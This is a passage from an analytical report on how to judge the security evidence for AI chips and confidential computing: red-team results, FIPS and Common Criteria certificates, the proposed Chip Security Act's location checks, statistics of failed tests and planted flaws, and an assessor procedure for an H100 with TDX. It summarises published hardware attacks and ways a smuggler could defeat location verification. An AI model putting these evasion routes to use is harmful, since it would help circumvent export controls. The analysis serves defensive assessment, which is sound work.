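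Expectations beyond this are mostly extrapolated from ordinary software, where AI systems have become much better at finding and exploiting flaws. The extrapolation is fairly reliable for firmware whose code the tester can read, because firmware is software too. It is less reliable for closed firmware that someone first has to extract from a chip, and least reliable for physical attacks. An AI system may help plan or interpret measurements, but someone still has to buy the chips, open them and wait for the equipment.

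AI mainly reduces R, the cost of developing an attack in the earlier formula. If AI cut the development cost of the class break in that example from $2 million to $200,000, the total for 10,000 chips would fall from $3 million to $1.2 million. The attack that needed laboratory work on every chip would still cost $500 million. So AI probably increases the danger from software attacks on many chips much more than the danger from attacks that need laboratory work on each chip.

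A red team's failure to break a chip becomes weaker evidence of robustness as attackers' tools improve. Suppose a buyer thought in 2024 that a chip had a 20% chance of being robust, and a red team then failed to break it. If the team had an 80% chance of finding any flaw that attackers of the time could exploit, the buyer's estimate should have risen to 56%. Attackers with better tools can now exploit flaws that were out of reach then. If the old team had only a 20% chance of finding a flaw that matters today, its failed attack should raise the estimate from 20% to only 24%.

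A successful attack remains informative until the maker repairs the flaw, but a failed attack becomes weaker evidence over time. A red-team report should therefore give the date of the test and name the AI tools the team used, and a buyer should discount a failed attack on firmware faster than a failed attack on an enclosure. Makers can partly offset this loss of evidence by repeating the automated part of the test on every firmware release, which is becoming cheap enough to do routinely. Attackers can run the same search on the same release, so the maker needs to finish before they do.

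## What do certificates and legal requirements show?

A security certificate is an official body's confirmation that a laboratory has checked a product against a written standard. The laboratory applies the same requirements to every product of a kind, so buyers can compare the results, whereas a red team chooses its own route to a goal. But a certificate covers only one version of the product, in one configuration, and only the attackers specified in the standard or by the maker.

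Governments can also make security features compulsory. The US Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in December 2026, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism against smuggling. The version offered in the House in June does not require anyone to attack the mechanism first.

### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. A module is a set of hardware, software or firmware that encrypts data, signs messages or stores keys, and its maker defines its boundary. The maker hires an accredited laboratory, which runs the module's algorithms on inputs with known answers, reads its documents and source code, and checks its physical protection. NIST and its Canadian partner agency review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate.

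The standard has four levels, which differ most visibly in physical protection:

| Level | Typical physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and circuits that erase secrets when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of attempts to get through the enclosure from any side, and protection against fault injection |

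Laboratories rate a module in several areas, and its overall level is its lowest rating. A level 2 module can rely on tamper-evident seals, and Johnston's team at Los Alamos needed a median of 43 seconds to defeat a seal. A level 2 certificate is therefore weak evidence that a module would withstand attack by an owner who can practise on spare modules.

The bigger gap is in testing for side channels. In the standard's first years, NIST had approved no such tests, and certificates usually marked this area as not applicable. A module could therefore be certified at a high level even if attackers could learn its keys by measuring its power use.

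### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard that covers many kinds of product, from smart cards to operating systems. The maker writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should withstand and the assumptions about its surroundings. A laboratory then evaluates whether the product meets this target.

The security target largely determines how much assurance the certificate gives. If the target assumes that only trusted staff have physical access to the machine, a processor could pass the evaluation and still be vulnerable to an attack like TEE.fail.

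Certificates usually give an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means the laboratory examined more evidence in more depth, but the product may have no more protections than one at a lower level. A separate five-grade scale covers the search for vulnerabilities. At the top grade, the product must resist attackers with "high attack potential". Makers often add a higher grade of vulnerability analysis to a mid-range assurance level and write the result as "EAL4+". The plus sign can stand for various additions, so a buyer has to look up which one the maker chose.

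### How laboratories score an attack

European smart-card laboratories measure attack potential in points, using the guide *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*. They give points for the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, the number of samples used up, and the equipment. They also give points for the use of "open samples", special chips on which the tester can load software or switch off protections. They score most factors twice, once for finding the attack and once for repeating it on another chip, and add up the points.

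The table applies the values in the guide's 2013 version to two hypothetical attacks that extract a key:

| Factor | Attack A: finding | Attack A: repeating | Attack B: finding | Attack B: repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month: 5 | Under a day: 3 | Over a month: 5 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Several kinds of expert: 7 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Critical secrets: 6 | Public: 0 |
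| Samples used | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 | Custom-built: 5 | Specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | Not needed: 0 | Not scored | Not needed: 0 | Not scored |
| Subtotal | 13 | 9 | 23 | 9 |

To pass at the top grade, a chip must resist every attack that scores below 31 points. Attack A scores 22 and attack B scores 32, so a chip open to attack A would fail, while one open only to attack B would pass.

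Yet both attacks are equally easy to repeat. Once somebody has found attack B, a proficient person can use it on another chip in less than a day. In the earlier cost formula, the points for finding an attack correspond to R and those for repeating it to c. Adding them lets a high R make up for a low c. That is reasonable for a bank card that protects one customer's money, but a poor fit for an export restriction on thousands of chips, where an owner incurs R only once. A government that adopted this method for AI chips should set a separate minimum score for repeating an attack.

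The scale also stops too early to assess the attackers who matter most to governments. Its highest ordinary value for time covers anything longer than a month, so six weeks and two years count the same. The earlier claim about export licences assumes an owner with two years and $10 million, and a score of 31 is not enough to tell whether a chip would withstand that owner's attacks.

Even so, the method suits AI chips better than FIPS 140-3 does in one respect. Smart-card laboratories routinely treat the device's holder as the attacker, because a customer may want to copy a pay-television card or add money to a travel card without paying. The owner of an AI chip may likewise be the attacker if they want to evade an export restriction.

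### Certified products that failed

In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published *EUCLEAK*, an attack on security chips from the German maker Infineon. The flaw was in Infineon's cryptographic library, where the time taken by one step in making a digital signature depended on a secret number. By measuring the chip's electromagnetic radiation for a few minutes, Roche could work out this number and then the signing key. He demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to accounts. The attack requires physical access to the device, specialised skills and laboratory equipment.

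According to Roche, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level of vulnerability analysis. If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would have been less than 2%. That chance would reach 50% only if each evaluation had about a 0.9% chance of finding it. It is more likely that the evaluations were not independent, since they covered products with the same library, and laboratories can reuse earlier results and tend to use similar methods. Eighty certificates for products that share a component may therefore be little better evidence about that component than one certificate.

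In 2019, Daniel Moghimi and three colleagues disclosed TPM-Fail, a set of timing attacks on trusted platform modules (TPMs), which store keys and record what a computer loads at start-up. A TPM from STMicroelectronics had a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+, but the time it took to sign a message depended on secret data. The researchers recovered its private key by timing fewer than 40,000 signatures. Intel's firmware-based TPM had a similar flaw, and they extracted a key from it over a network by timing about 45,000 connections to a server.

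TPM-Fail reflects worse on certification than *EUCLEAK*, because signature timing is among the first things a side-channel specialist would measure. Both cases show that a product can stay certified for years while it has a well-known type of flaw, but they don't show how often certified products fail.

### What a certificate is worth

Defenders of certification fairly reply that it is meant to remove common weaknesses and record what a laboratory tested, and that nobody should expect it to prove a product has no flaws. Testing against FIPS 140-3 can catch mistakes like AMD's microcode check, because the standard allows digital signatures only with approved hash functions, and CMAC, which AMD used, isn't one. A laboratory would probably have rejected the design if the check had been inside the module's boundary.

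In the earlier example, reading a chip's data sheet raised a buyer's estimate of the chance that the chip was robust from 20% to 22%. If 95% of robust chips and 40% of weak ones would pass a certain evaluation, a certificate from it would raise the estimate from 20% to 37%. These percentages are invented, but a certificate is more informative than a list of features as long as the evaluation rejects a good share of weak products.

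Certification can also delay security fixes. A certificate covers one version, so a maker that fixes a flaw may have to have the new version evaluated again. When *EUCLEAK* appeared, Infineon had already corrected its library, but as far as Roche knew, the corrected version had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A buyer who must use certified products may therefore have to keep a version with a known flaw. It would be better to let buyers install a security fix at once and require the new certificate within a fixed time.

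### Certificates and standards for AI chips

A certificate for an AI chip is likely to cover only part of it. On a GPU, that part would probably be the cryptographic module in one of its control processors. A FIPS certificate for this module would be good evidence that it encrypts correctly, but almost no evidence about the GPU's firewall, other firmware or memory, or about the CPU that GPU-CC depends on.

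NIST and the Common Criteria bodies publish searchable lists of certificates. A buyer whose supplier calls a chip "FIPS certified" should look up the entry and compare the module's name, boundary and firmware version with those of the chip on offer. In a Common Criteria certification, the security target shows which attackers the maker assumed. The firmware fingerprints in SAFE reports make the version check easier.

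A standard written for AI hardware could cover more of the chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends that NIST lead an independent review of standards and feasibility before the United States requires any chip-level controls. CSIS hopes the review would separate workable technologies from the unproven claims of start-ups. NIST already has some of the groundwork. *Hardware Security Failure Scenarios*, published in 2024 by Peter Mell and Irena Bojanova of NIST, describes 98 ways hardware weaknesses can lead to a security failure. This catalogue helps testers notice what they have left out, but it doesn't measure how hard any particular chip is to attack.

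FIPS 140-3's security levels and public list of certificates would be a useful model for an AI chip standard. That standard would also need to specify the attacker each level is meant to resist and require a real attempt to break the product, both of which FIPS has largely lacked. For the higher levels, the attacker should be the chip's owner.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Eight members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. The bill aims to stop controlled chips from reaching China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In early December, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according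 to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to release and pass the final text, but has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The bill at first barely defined its central term, "chip security mechanism". An early text from the House Select Committee on China defines it as a security mechanism that is physical or uses software, firmware or hardware. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version that the bill's lead sponsor offered for the House defence bill in June, is more specific. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require such a mechanism for AI chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The text covers data-centre chips but excludes CPUs.

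The text gives four kinds of mechanism, which depend on very different things:

| Mechanism | What it depends on | How a dishonest owner might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories on site | Inspectors | Moving chips between visits |
| Periodic attestations by a trusted company | The company's honesty and its control of the chips | False statements, or theft the company has not noticed |
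| Location checks through messages to a trusted server | The chip's keys and firmware | Extracting a key or altering the firmware |
| Anything else the Secretary finds convincing | Depends on the mechanism | Depends on the mechanism |

In the Act, an "attestation" is a company's statement that it can account for its chips, rather than the signed report that a chip produces. A chip could therefore comply without any new security features, even if its existing ones go unused.

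Audits can work well if owners can't predict them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the act's text calls for periodic inspections but doesn't require them to be random. Suppose an owner secretly lends its chips to a forbidden customer for three months a year. An inspector who always comes in the same week will never notice, while one who comes on a random day has a 25% chance of finding the chips gone. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is about inspection rather than law, and the Department of Commerce could address it by requiring random inspections in its regulations.

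### Does the Act require anyone to attack the mechanism?

Huizenga's text does not require a red-team test, a bug bounty, an independent audit or a certificate. Its closest requirement is a study of possible improvements, which the Secretary would have to conduct within two years of the Act becoming law and annually for three more years. The Secretary would have to assess methods of preventing tampering, including how susceptible they are to manipulation and what it would cost to defeat them at scale.

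Congress has good reason to ask what it would cost to defeat a protection at scale, because that figure is close to the cost per chip that a red team would measure. But the Secretary could answer from documents and interviews, without anyone attacking a chip. The study also comes a year after the first mechanisms are due. If it leads to better ones, the Secretary "may" require them within another two years, but doesn't have to. Stronger protection might therefore never arrive, or could arrive four years after the Act, as Rehman calculates.

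Other provisions also limit the strength of the first mechanism. It must use techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law, and the Secretary need not require location checks that involve physical changes to hardware. A location check would therefore rely on the keys, secure boot and attestation that chips already have, and would inherit any flaws in them.

The wording seems to have weakened in places. In the committee's March version, as Rehman quotes it, the final rule "includes" a duty to report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there are signs of tampering. In Huizenga's June version, the rule "may include" this duty.

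The Act does not prevent the Department of Commerce from demanding tests. It would have to consult experts in hardware security, and it could decide that verification is "reliable" only if an independent team has tried to make the verification give false results. The department would have nine months to propose regulations.

### Feasible or secure?

Most of the public dispute has been about whether chip makers can build the mechanism. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's reply to such objections, says prototypes already run on the H100 and that NVIDIA has called software-based location verification technically feasible.

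The claim that tracking is infeasible has since become hard to defend. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says NVIDIA staff told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could track its chips. This is weak evidence, since NVIDIA put nothing in writing and has not confirmed the account. Better evidence came a few weeks later. Eastland reports that NVIDIA will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits.

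A tracker that works may still not withstand attack. The prototypes and Fleet Intelligence show that software can locate chips when their owner cooperates, but a smuggler won't cooperate. CAIS Action Fund complains of a catch-22, in which trade associations oppose deployment and then object that nobody has tested the technology at global scale. The complaint is reasonable about scale but doesn't apply to adversarial testing, because a red team could attack the mechanism on a few dozen chips before anyone deploys it.

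### How a location check could fail

In the method that supporters favour, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long this takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × (round-trip time − chip's processing time) ÷ 2

If the round trip takes 3 milliseconds, including 1 millisecond for the chip to sign, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away. CAIS Action Fund expects an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 kilometres).

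Critics cited by CSIS object that an owner could deceive such a check with proxies, VPNs (services that route traffic through another place) or artificial delays. This is a serious problem for a system that calculates a position from several servers by treating every delay as a measure of distance, but much less serious if the server uses the time only as an upper limit on distance. These methods slow the reply, so they can make a chip in Singapore seem too far away, but they cannot make a chip in Beijing seem to be in Singapore.

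The assumed processing time is a weaker point. If the server allows 5 milliseconds for the signature and the owner finds a way to produce it in 1, the chip could be 400 kilometres further away than the server calculates. The keys matter even more, because someone who extracted a chip's key could have another device sign replies at the approved address while the chip ran elsewhere. CSIS objects that the bill does not specify how to verify a location if the TEE is compromised, and TEE.fail showed that this concern is realistic, at least for CPUs.

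A smuggler may not need to break a chip's security features. The text does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, so a chip that never replies could go on working. CSIS points out that some data centres have no internet connection and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply does not prove smuggling. The regulations would therefore need a deadline after which a missing reply triggers an inspection. CAIS Action Fund notes that isolated data centres could use audits instead, but this works only if owners cannot choose the weakest mechanism for the chips they intend to divert.

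### Is an untested mechanism better than none?

The bill's sponsors concede in a letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office that "no tool is foolproof". They are right that a mechanism can be useful without stopping every attacker. Many smugglers use shell companies and false papers and may not know how to attack hardware. Even a simple check would force them to hire someone who does, and would give investigators a reason to look at particular shipments.

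The cost of location checks also seems modest. CSIS puts the firmware update at under $1 million, and a network of 100 to 500 trusted servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By comparison, CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. That is about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. In the earlier example, a class break that an owner used on 10,000 chips cost an average of $300 per chip, less than 1% of this value. If someone found and shared such an attack, the check would hardly slow organised smuggling.

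CSIS also raises objections that testing would not resolve. A chip's location does not show who is using it, since a Chinese company can rent a chip in Singapore over the internet. Foreign customers may also distrust chips that report to an American server, and buy from other suppliers. CAIS Action Fund replies that with verification, the United States could allow more exports to partners because it would have less reason to fear smuggling through them.

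That reply makes the strength of the mechanism more important. Under Huizenga's text, the Secretary would recommend where export rules could become more flexible for chips that have these mechanisms. The government loses little if it adds a weak check to its present controls, but if it then permits shipments it would otherwise have refused, a weak check could lead to more diversion than no check at all. O'Gara and colleagues think governments might need extremely high confidence in such mechanisms before rolling back export controls.

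According to Newsroom America, Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Owners of forbidden chips would have a more direct reason to break this check than a location check, which only reports where a chip is. A requirement for adversarial testing would be easier to add to the regulations for location checks now than after companies have shipped chips whose licence checks nobody has tried to defeat.

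## How should the evidence be combined into a judgement?

Someone who has collected a chip's data sheet, bounty record, audit reports and certificates still has to judge how likely the chip is to withstand a particular attacker. The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate, above all the chance that a given test would have found a flaw if there was one.

### When a test finds nothing

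Let q be the probability, before a test, that the chip has a flaw the stated attacker could exploit. Let p be the test's detection power, the probability that the testers would find such a flaw if it exists. If they find nothing, the new probability of a flaw is:

q × (1 − p) ÷ [q × (1 − p) + (1 − q)]

If testers find no flaw, the probability that the chip still has one is a fraction. The numerator is the probability that a flaw exists and the testers missed it. The denominator is the numerator plus the probability that there was no flaw to find. Finding no flaw has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ (1 − p) in the chip's favour, where p is the probability that the testers would find a flaw if one existed.

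For a chip with q = 0.70, the results are:

| Evidence | Probability of an exploitable flaw |
|---|---|
| No test | 0.70 |
| One failed test with power 0.05 | 0.69 |
| One failed test with power 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Two independent failed tests with power 0.50 each | 0.37 |
| One failed test with power 0.90 | 0.19 |

A buyer who hears only that testers found nothing can't tell whether to lower the estimate by one percentage point or by fifty.

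A starting value of 0.70 seems reasonable because all three audits of Intel's TDX found vulnerabilities, and the Los Alamos team defeated every seal it studied in detail. For a new and complicated feature, q could well be 0.90, and one test with power 0.50 that found no vulnerability would then lower it to 0.82. An assessor should write down q before reading the test results, because it is easy to pick a value afterwards that gives the desired answer.

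The figure of 0.37 for two tests assumes that the second team is as likely to find a flaw the first team missed as any other flaw. Usually it is less likely to, because the flaws left after a competent search are harder to find, and because teams tend to use similar tools and read the same documents. If the second team has only a 20% chance of finding what the first missed, the probability of a flaw falls to 0.48 instead of 0.37. If the second team repeats the first team's work, the probability stays at 0.54. This is roughly what happened with the 80 evaluations of products that shared Infineon's faulty library.

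Scope matters even more than method. A test's power is approximately:

p = share of the relevant flaws that are in scope × chance of finding one that is in scope

Suppose a buyer fears an operator who can open the server, and 90% of the flaws this operator could use require equipment inside the case. A bounty that excludes physical attacks then covers only the other 10%. Even if participants would find 80% of those, the bounty's power against this operator is 0.08, and an unclaimed reward lowers q only from 0.70 to 0.68. If the bounty excludes every attack the buyer fears, its power is zero, however many people take part.

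### Measuring detection power with planted flaws

Testers rarely know their own detection power. One way to measure it is to plant known flaws in a product and count how many the testers find. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) mentions this method in its survey of ways to predict undiscovered vulnerabilities.

The best public data for chips come from Hack@DAC, a contest that Intel engineers and two universities have run since 2018. *Raising Awareness of Hardware Security Weaknesses* (Kanuparthi and Khattri, 2025) describes how it works. The organisers take an open-source chip design, add protections typical of commercial chips, and insert flaws modelled on published ones. They put variants of the same flaw in several places to test whether automated tools find every instance. Teams receive the complete design and a threat model, and have two months for the first round. Finalists get another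 48 hours. Since 2021 the organisers have used OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, so the contest now tests how well people find flaws in the kind of component that an AI chip's other checks depend on.

*When a Patch is Not Enough* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2018) gives detailed results for the first contest, which 54 teams entered. It lists 31 flaws in PULPissimo, a small processor design. The organisers had planted 21 of these, and the other 10 were already there. The teams relied on reading the code and simulating the chip. The researchers separately tried formal verification, using commercial tools that check mathematically whether a design has a stated property.

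| | Planted flaws | Flaws already in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Total listed | 21 | 10 |
| Found by contest teams | 10 | 9 |
| Found with formal verification | 9 | 6 |
| Found by both | 3 | 5 |
| Found by neither | 5 | 0 |

Detection power can be measured only on the planted flaws, because nobody can list the original flaws that everyone missed. The teams found 10 of 21, or 48%, and formal verification found 43%. The 48% is for all the teams together, so a single team's detection power would be lower. The researchers who used formal verification already knew the flaws, so 43% is a best case for the tools of the time. Even so, they could express only 17 of the 31 flaws as properties that the tools could check. On the other hand, the final on PULPissimo lasted only eight hours, and tools have since improved. Kanuparthi and Khattri report that most teams in the two latest contests used AI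 tools for everything they submitted, but give no detection rates.

Detection rates also differ widely between types of flaw, which an average doesn't show. The formal tools were good at finding wrongly set address ranges but poor at finding leaks of secrets. Neither method revealed that the design kept an encryption key in unprotected memory. The firmware controls where that key is stored, but both the teams and the tools examined only the hardware design. Secure boot and attestation on an AI chip also depend on hardware and firmware together. A team that finds half of all planted flaws might find almost none that involve both, so an assessor should ask for detection rates by type.

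Planted flaws also help to estimate how many real ones remain:

estimated real flaws = real flaws found ÷ share of planted flaws found

The teams found nine real flaws in PULPissimo. If real flaws are as hard to find as planted ones, the total is about 19 (nine divided by 0.48), so the teams may have missed roughly ten. Formal verification revealed one of those. The assumption is doubtful, but the exercise is useful even without the estimate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Hacking SoC IP Under Pressure* reports that some student teams at the 2019 contest found bugs that the organisers had introduced by accident.

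The method's main weakness is that organisers can plant only the kinds of flaw they think of. Hack@DAC copies published flaws, while an attacker may look for a new kind. Results on planted flaws therefore probably overstate a team's ability to find the flaws that matter most. A chip maker could still learn much from such tests. It could give auditors a special firmware build with 20 planted flaws, or an old release whose flaws it has since repaired, and publish the share the auditors found alongside their report.

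### Estimating what two teams missed

A maker that doesn't want to plant flaws can instead estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between two separate teams' findings, using the formula given for the TDX audits. If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 4 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 30. Together the teams have found 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain undiscovered.

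This works only under several conditions:

- Both teams examine the same version, and nobody repairs flaws between the two searches.
- A flaw that one team finds is no more and no less likely than the others to be found by the second team.
- The teams can tell whether two reports describe the same flaw.

The second condition is the least realistic. Easy flaws usually make the estimate too low, which is more dangerous than making it too high. If the teams use very different methods, the estimate is instead too high, because each team finds flaws that the other's method would miss.

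The PULPissimo results allow a rough check, because the number of planted flaws is known. Formal verification found nine, the contest teams found ten, and three were on both lists, which gives an overlap estimate of 30. The real number was 21, so the estimate was too high, probably because people reading code and tools checking properties are good at finding different flaws. A buyer can therefore treat an overlap estimate from two similar teams as a minimum, but not one from two very different teams.

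Small numbers make the estimate unstable too. In the example with 12 and 10 flaws, an overlap of 2 instead of 4 would double the estimated total to 60, and an overlap of 6 would reduce it to 20. With more than two testers, statisticians can drop some of the assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts the available models by whether they allow for differences in how easy bugs are to find and in how skilled testers are. In its worked example, six samples of test reports contain 12 different bugs, and the model predicts 24 in total.

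The teams also have to work separately. Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* how they searched the OpenTitan design as contestants, using simulation, formal verification, automatic code checks, a language model, and fuzzing, which feeds a design large numbers of generated inputs. One flaw, in the circuit that erases secrets from a cryptographic block, is in their lists for three of these methods. They deliberately used the results of one method to direct the next, so the overlap doesn't suggest that the flaw was easy to find, as it normally would, and it can't be used to estimate what they missed. Combining methods like this is still sensible for a contestant, or for a maker who wants to find as many flaws as possible.

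*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that overlap estimates do not work for fuzzing by itself, because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause and because the results are not statistically independent. The paper concludes that fuzzing provides little or no evidence about the remaining vulnerabilities.

*STADS* (2018) is more optimistic and borrows a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they haven't seen from the number they have seen exactly once. If a fuzzer tries a million inputs and 20 behaviours appear only once, the chance that the next input will produce a new behaviour is about 20 in a million. This also gives an upper limit on the risk from an undiscovered error, but only for errors that the fuzzer could reach. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered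 Defect* (2026) applies the same idea to bugs that users report. In simulations, its estimates were slightly too high on average, as intended.

The two views are compatible. The ecological method can estimate how often random inputs or ordinary users will run into something new. A low estimate is good evidence of reliability but weak evidence of security, because attackers choose their inputs deliberately and may be looking for the very flaw that only one user in a billion would trigger.

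### Why counts of known flaws mislead

Buyers often compare makers by the number of vulnerabilities each has published. Intel (2026) claims in its platform security report that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware than Intel did from 2023 to 2025. Intel says the comparison uses public data from the two companies' websites.

Such a count combines three quantities:

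published flaws = flaws present × share found × share published

Suppose company A's products have 100 flaws, and it finds 30% of them and publishes 60% of those, or 18 flaws. Company B's products have 80 flaws, and it finds 50% and publishes 80% of those, or 32. B has published 78% more flaws than A, but if both repair everything they find, A has 70 flaws left and B has 40. These numbers are invented, and the opposite could be true of AMD and Intel, so the percentage difference in published flaws isn't enough to tell which company has fewer flaws left.

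Each of the three quantities could differ between the two companies. They have different amounts of code and may divide it differently into "confidential computing firmware" and other categories. They also put different amounts of effort into finding flaws, and a thorough audit raises a maker's count. Whether a maker publishes a flaw depends on its own rules. Intel declined to issue CVEs for two physical attacks on its processors, and the ten flaws Google found in TDX before its release never received CVE numbers.

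The choice of dates can also affect the comparison. Google's second team found five TDX vulnerabilities in 2025, but Intel did not disclose them until February 2026. If Intel counted by date of disclosure, the comparison leaves out those five and the TDX flaws announced in August 2026.

A percentage also doesn't show how many flaws were counted. If one company has 77% more flaws than another, the counts could be 23 and 13, or 177 and 100. If both companies had the same underlying rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 23 to 13 about one time in eight, but would almost never produce one as large as 177 to 100.

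The flaws also differ in seriousness. AMD's faulty microcode check counts as one flaw, although it affected five generations of processors. Weighting flaws by their severity scores only partly helps. Intel's report also describes StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that could let a malicious host take full control of a confidential virtual machine. It scores 3.2 out of 10, but it is among the worst possible flaws for a customer who wants protection from the host.

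In a second comparison in Intel's report, outside researchers found ten vulnerabilities in AMD processors released since the beginning of 2023 and one in Intel's. This is somewhat better evidence because it does not depend on how much each company's own staff find and publish, but it still depends on which chips outsiders study. Gu and colleagues cite twice as many works on weaknesses in AMD's SEV-SNP as in Intel's TDX, which could mean that SEV-SNP is weaker or that more people have studied it.

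Together, the figures are a modest reason to think that Intel's recent processors have fewer easily found flaws, but they are not good evidence that TDX would withstand a determined attacker better than SEV-SNP. A fairer comparison would give the same team the same number of weeks and equivalent access to both.

### What happens after a break

Whether a buyer can rely on a chip again after a successful attack depends on the repair, which has four parts.

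The flaw itself has to be repairable. Flaws in firmware usually are, but those in circuits are not. Dessouky and colleagues explain that a microcode update can sometimes work around a flaw in a processor's circuits, but it can make only a small number of changes, often slows the processor, and does not remove the flaw. Neither the immutable start-up code in the Tegra X1 nor the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploited could be corrected in chips already sold.

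Next, somebody has to block the old firmware. Rollback protection does not stop an owner from keeping the old version by never updating, so a remote party gets stronger protection by refusing any attestation report that shows an old version. A cloud customer can enforce that refusal by withholding its data. A government has less leverage, because the chip may keep working after the government refuses its report.

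New firmware does not make a stolen key secret again, so the maker has to revoke the key, and customers have to check the list of revoked keys. Revoking a key used by only one chip disables that chip, but if 100,000 chips share the key, revoking it also cuts off every honest owner, so the maker will be reluctant to do it. The H100 derives its attestation key partly from measurements of its firmware, so an update should replace a stolen attestation key. It would not help if the attacker had extracted the secret underlying it from the chip's fuses.

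Speed is the fourth part, and makers and operators both affect it. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) distinguishes the share of known vulnerabilities that a maker has fixed from the share of published ones that an operator has patched in its own systems. If a maker has fixed 18 of 20 published flaws and a cloud company has installed 12 of the fixes, the first share is 90% and the second is 60%. The cloud company's customers are exposed to the other eight published flaws. The paper argues that unfixed flaws used to be mostly undiscovered, whereas organisations now often find a flaw, record it and release the product anyway. It adds that the only usable public data are about what operators have patched.

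Exposure starts when the first attacker finds the flaw, which may be long before it is disclosed. Fixing the flaw later does not undo the theft of data, so an assessor should ask how long the secret has to be kept. A fix within three months may be fast enough for an export restriction that applies for years, but too slow to protect a model's weights, because they need to leak only once.

### A procedure for an outside assessor

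An assessor who has no access to the maker's files can still work through seven steps:

1. Claim. Name the asset, the chip, the CPU it works with, and the firmware versions, so that a single attack could refute the claim.
2. Attacker. State the access, budget, time and fear of discovery.
3. Coverage. List every route by which this attacker could defeat the claim, and note which tests covered each one.
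4. Testers. Find out who they were, who paid them, how long they worked, what materials they had, and whether they have shown that they can find planted flaws.
5. Results. Look first for a successful attack within the stated limits. Only if there is none should the assessor use the formula for failed tests.
6. Repair. Check whether the maker has fixed each known flaw, and whether somebody refuses old firmware and revoked keys.
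7. Age. Reduce the weight of failed tests on older versions, or by testers with weaker tools than attackers have now.

The claim that a chip's security features withstand attack holds only if every route of attack is closed. If there are five independent routes and each has a 90% chance of being closed, the chance that all are closed is 59%. A long report on one route can't make up for having no tests of another, so the assessor should usually ask next about the least-tested route.

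Judgements about the same chip can differ greatly from one claim to another. The following examples use an H100 in a server with a fifth-generation Intel Xeon processor and TDX.

### Does it hide data from a cloud administrator?

The claim could read:

*An administrator who controls all the software on the host, but cannot touch the server, cannot read a customer's data with $100,000 and six months of work.*

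Under GPU-CC's threat model, this attacker can also replace the GPU's firmware and move the GPU from one virtual machine to another. The public evidence for each route is uneven:

| Route | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TDX module | Three audit teams with source code | Serious flaws, since repaired; more announced in August 2026 |
| CPU microcode and circuits | None of the three audit teams | Intel has repaired several microcode flaws |
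| Patterns of memory access | University researchers and a member of Google's audit team | A working attack that reconstructs prompts |
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Gu and colleagues | Some leaks of metadata; main data path unknown |
| GPU firmware and firewall | Gu and colleagues, from outside | A scan of register reads, but no test of writes or of the firmware itself |

As worded, the claim is false for users of language models. TDXRay reconstructed their prompts with control of the host's software and no physical access, which the claim's limits allow. This attack is enough to refute the claim without any calculation, however many audits find no flaws.

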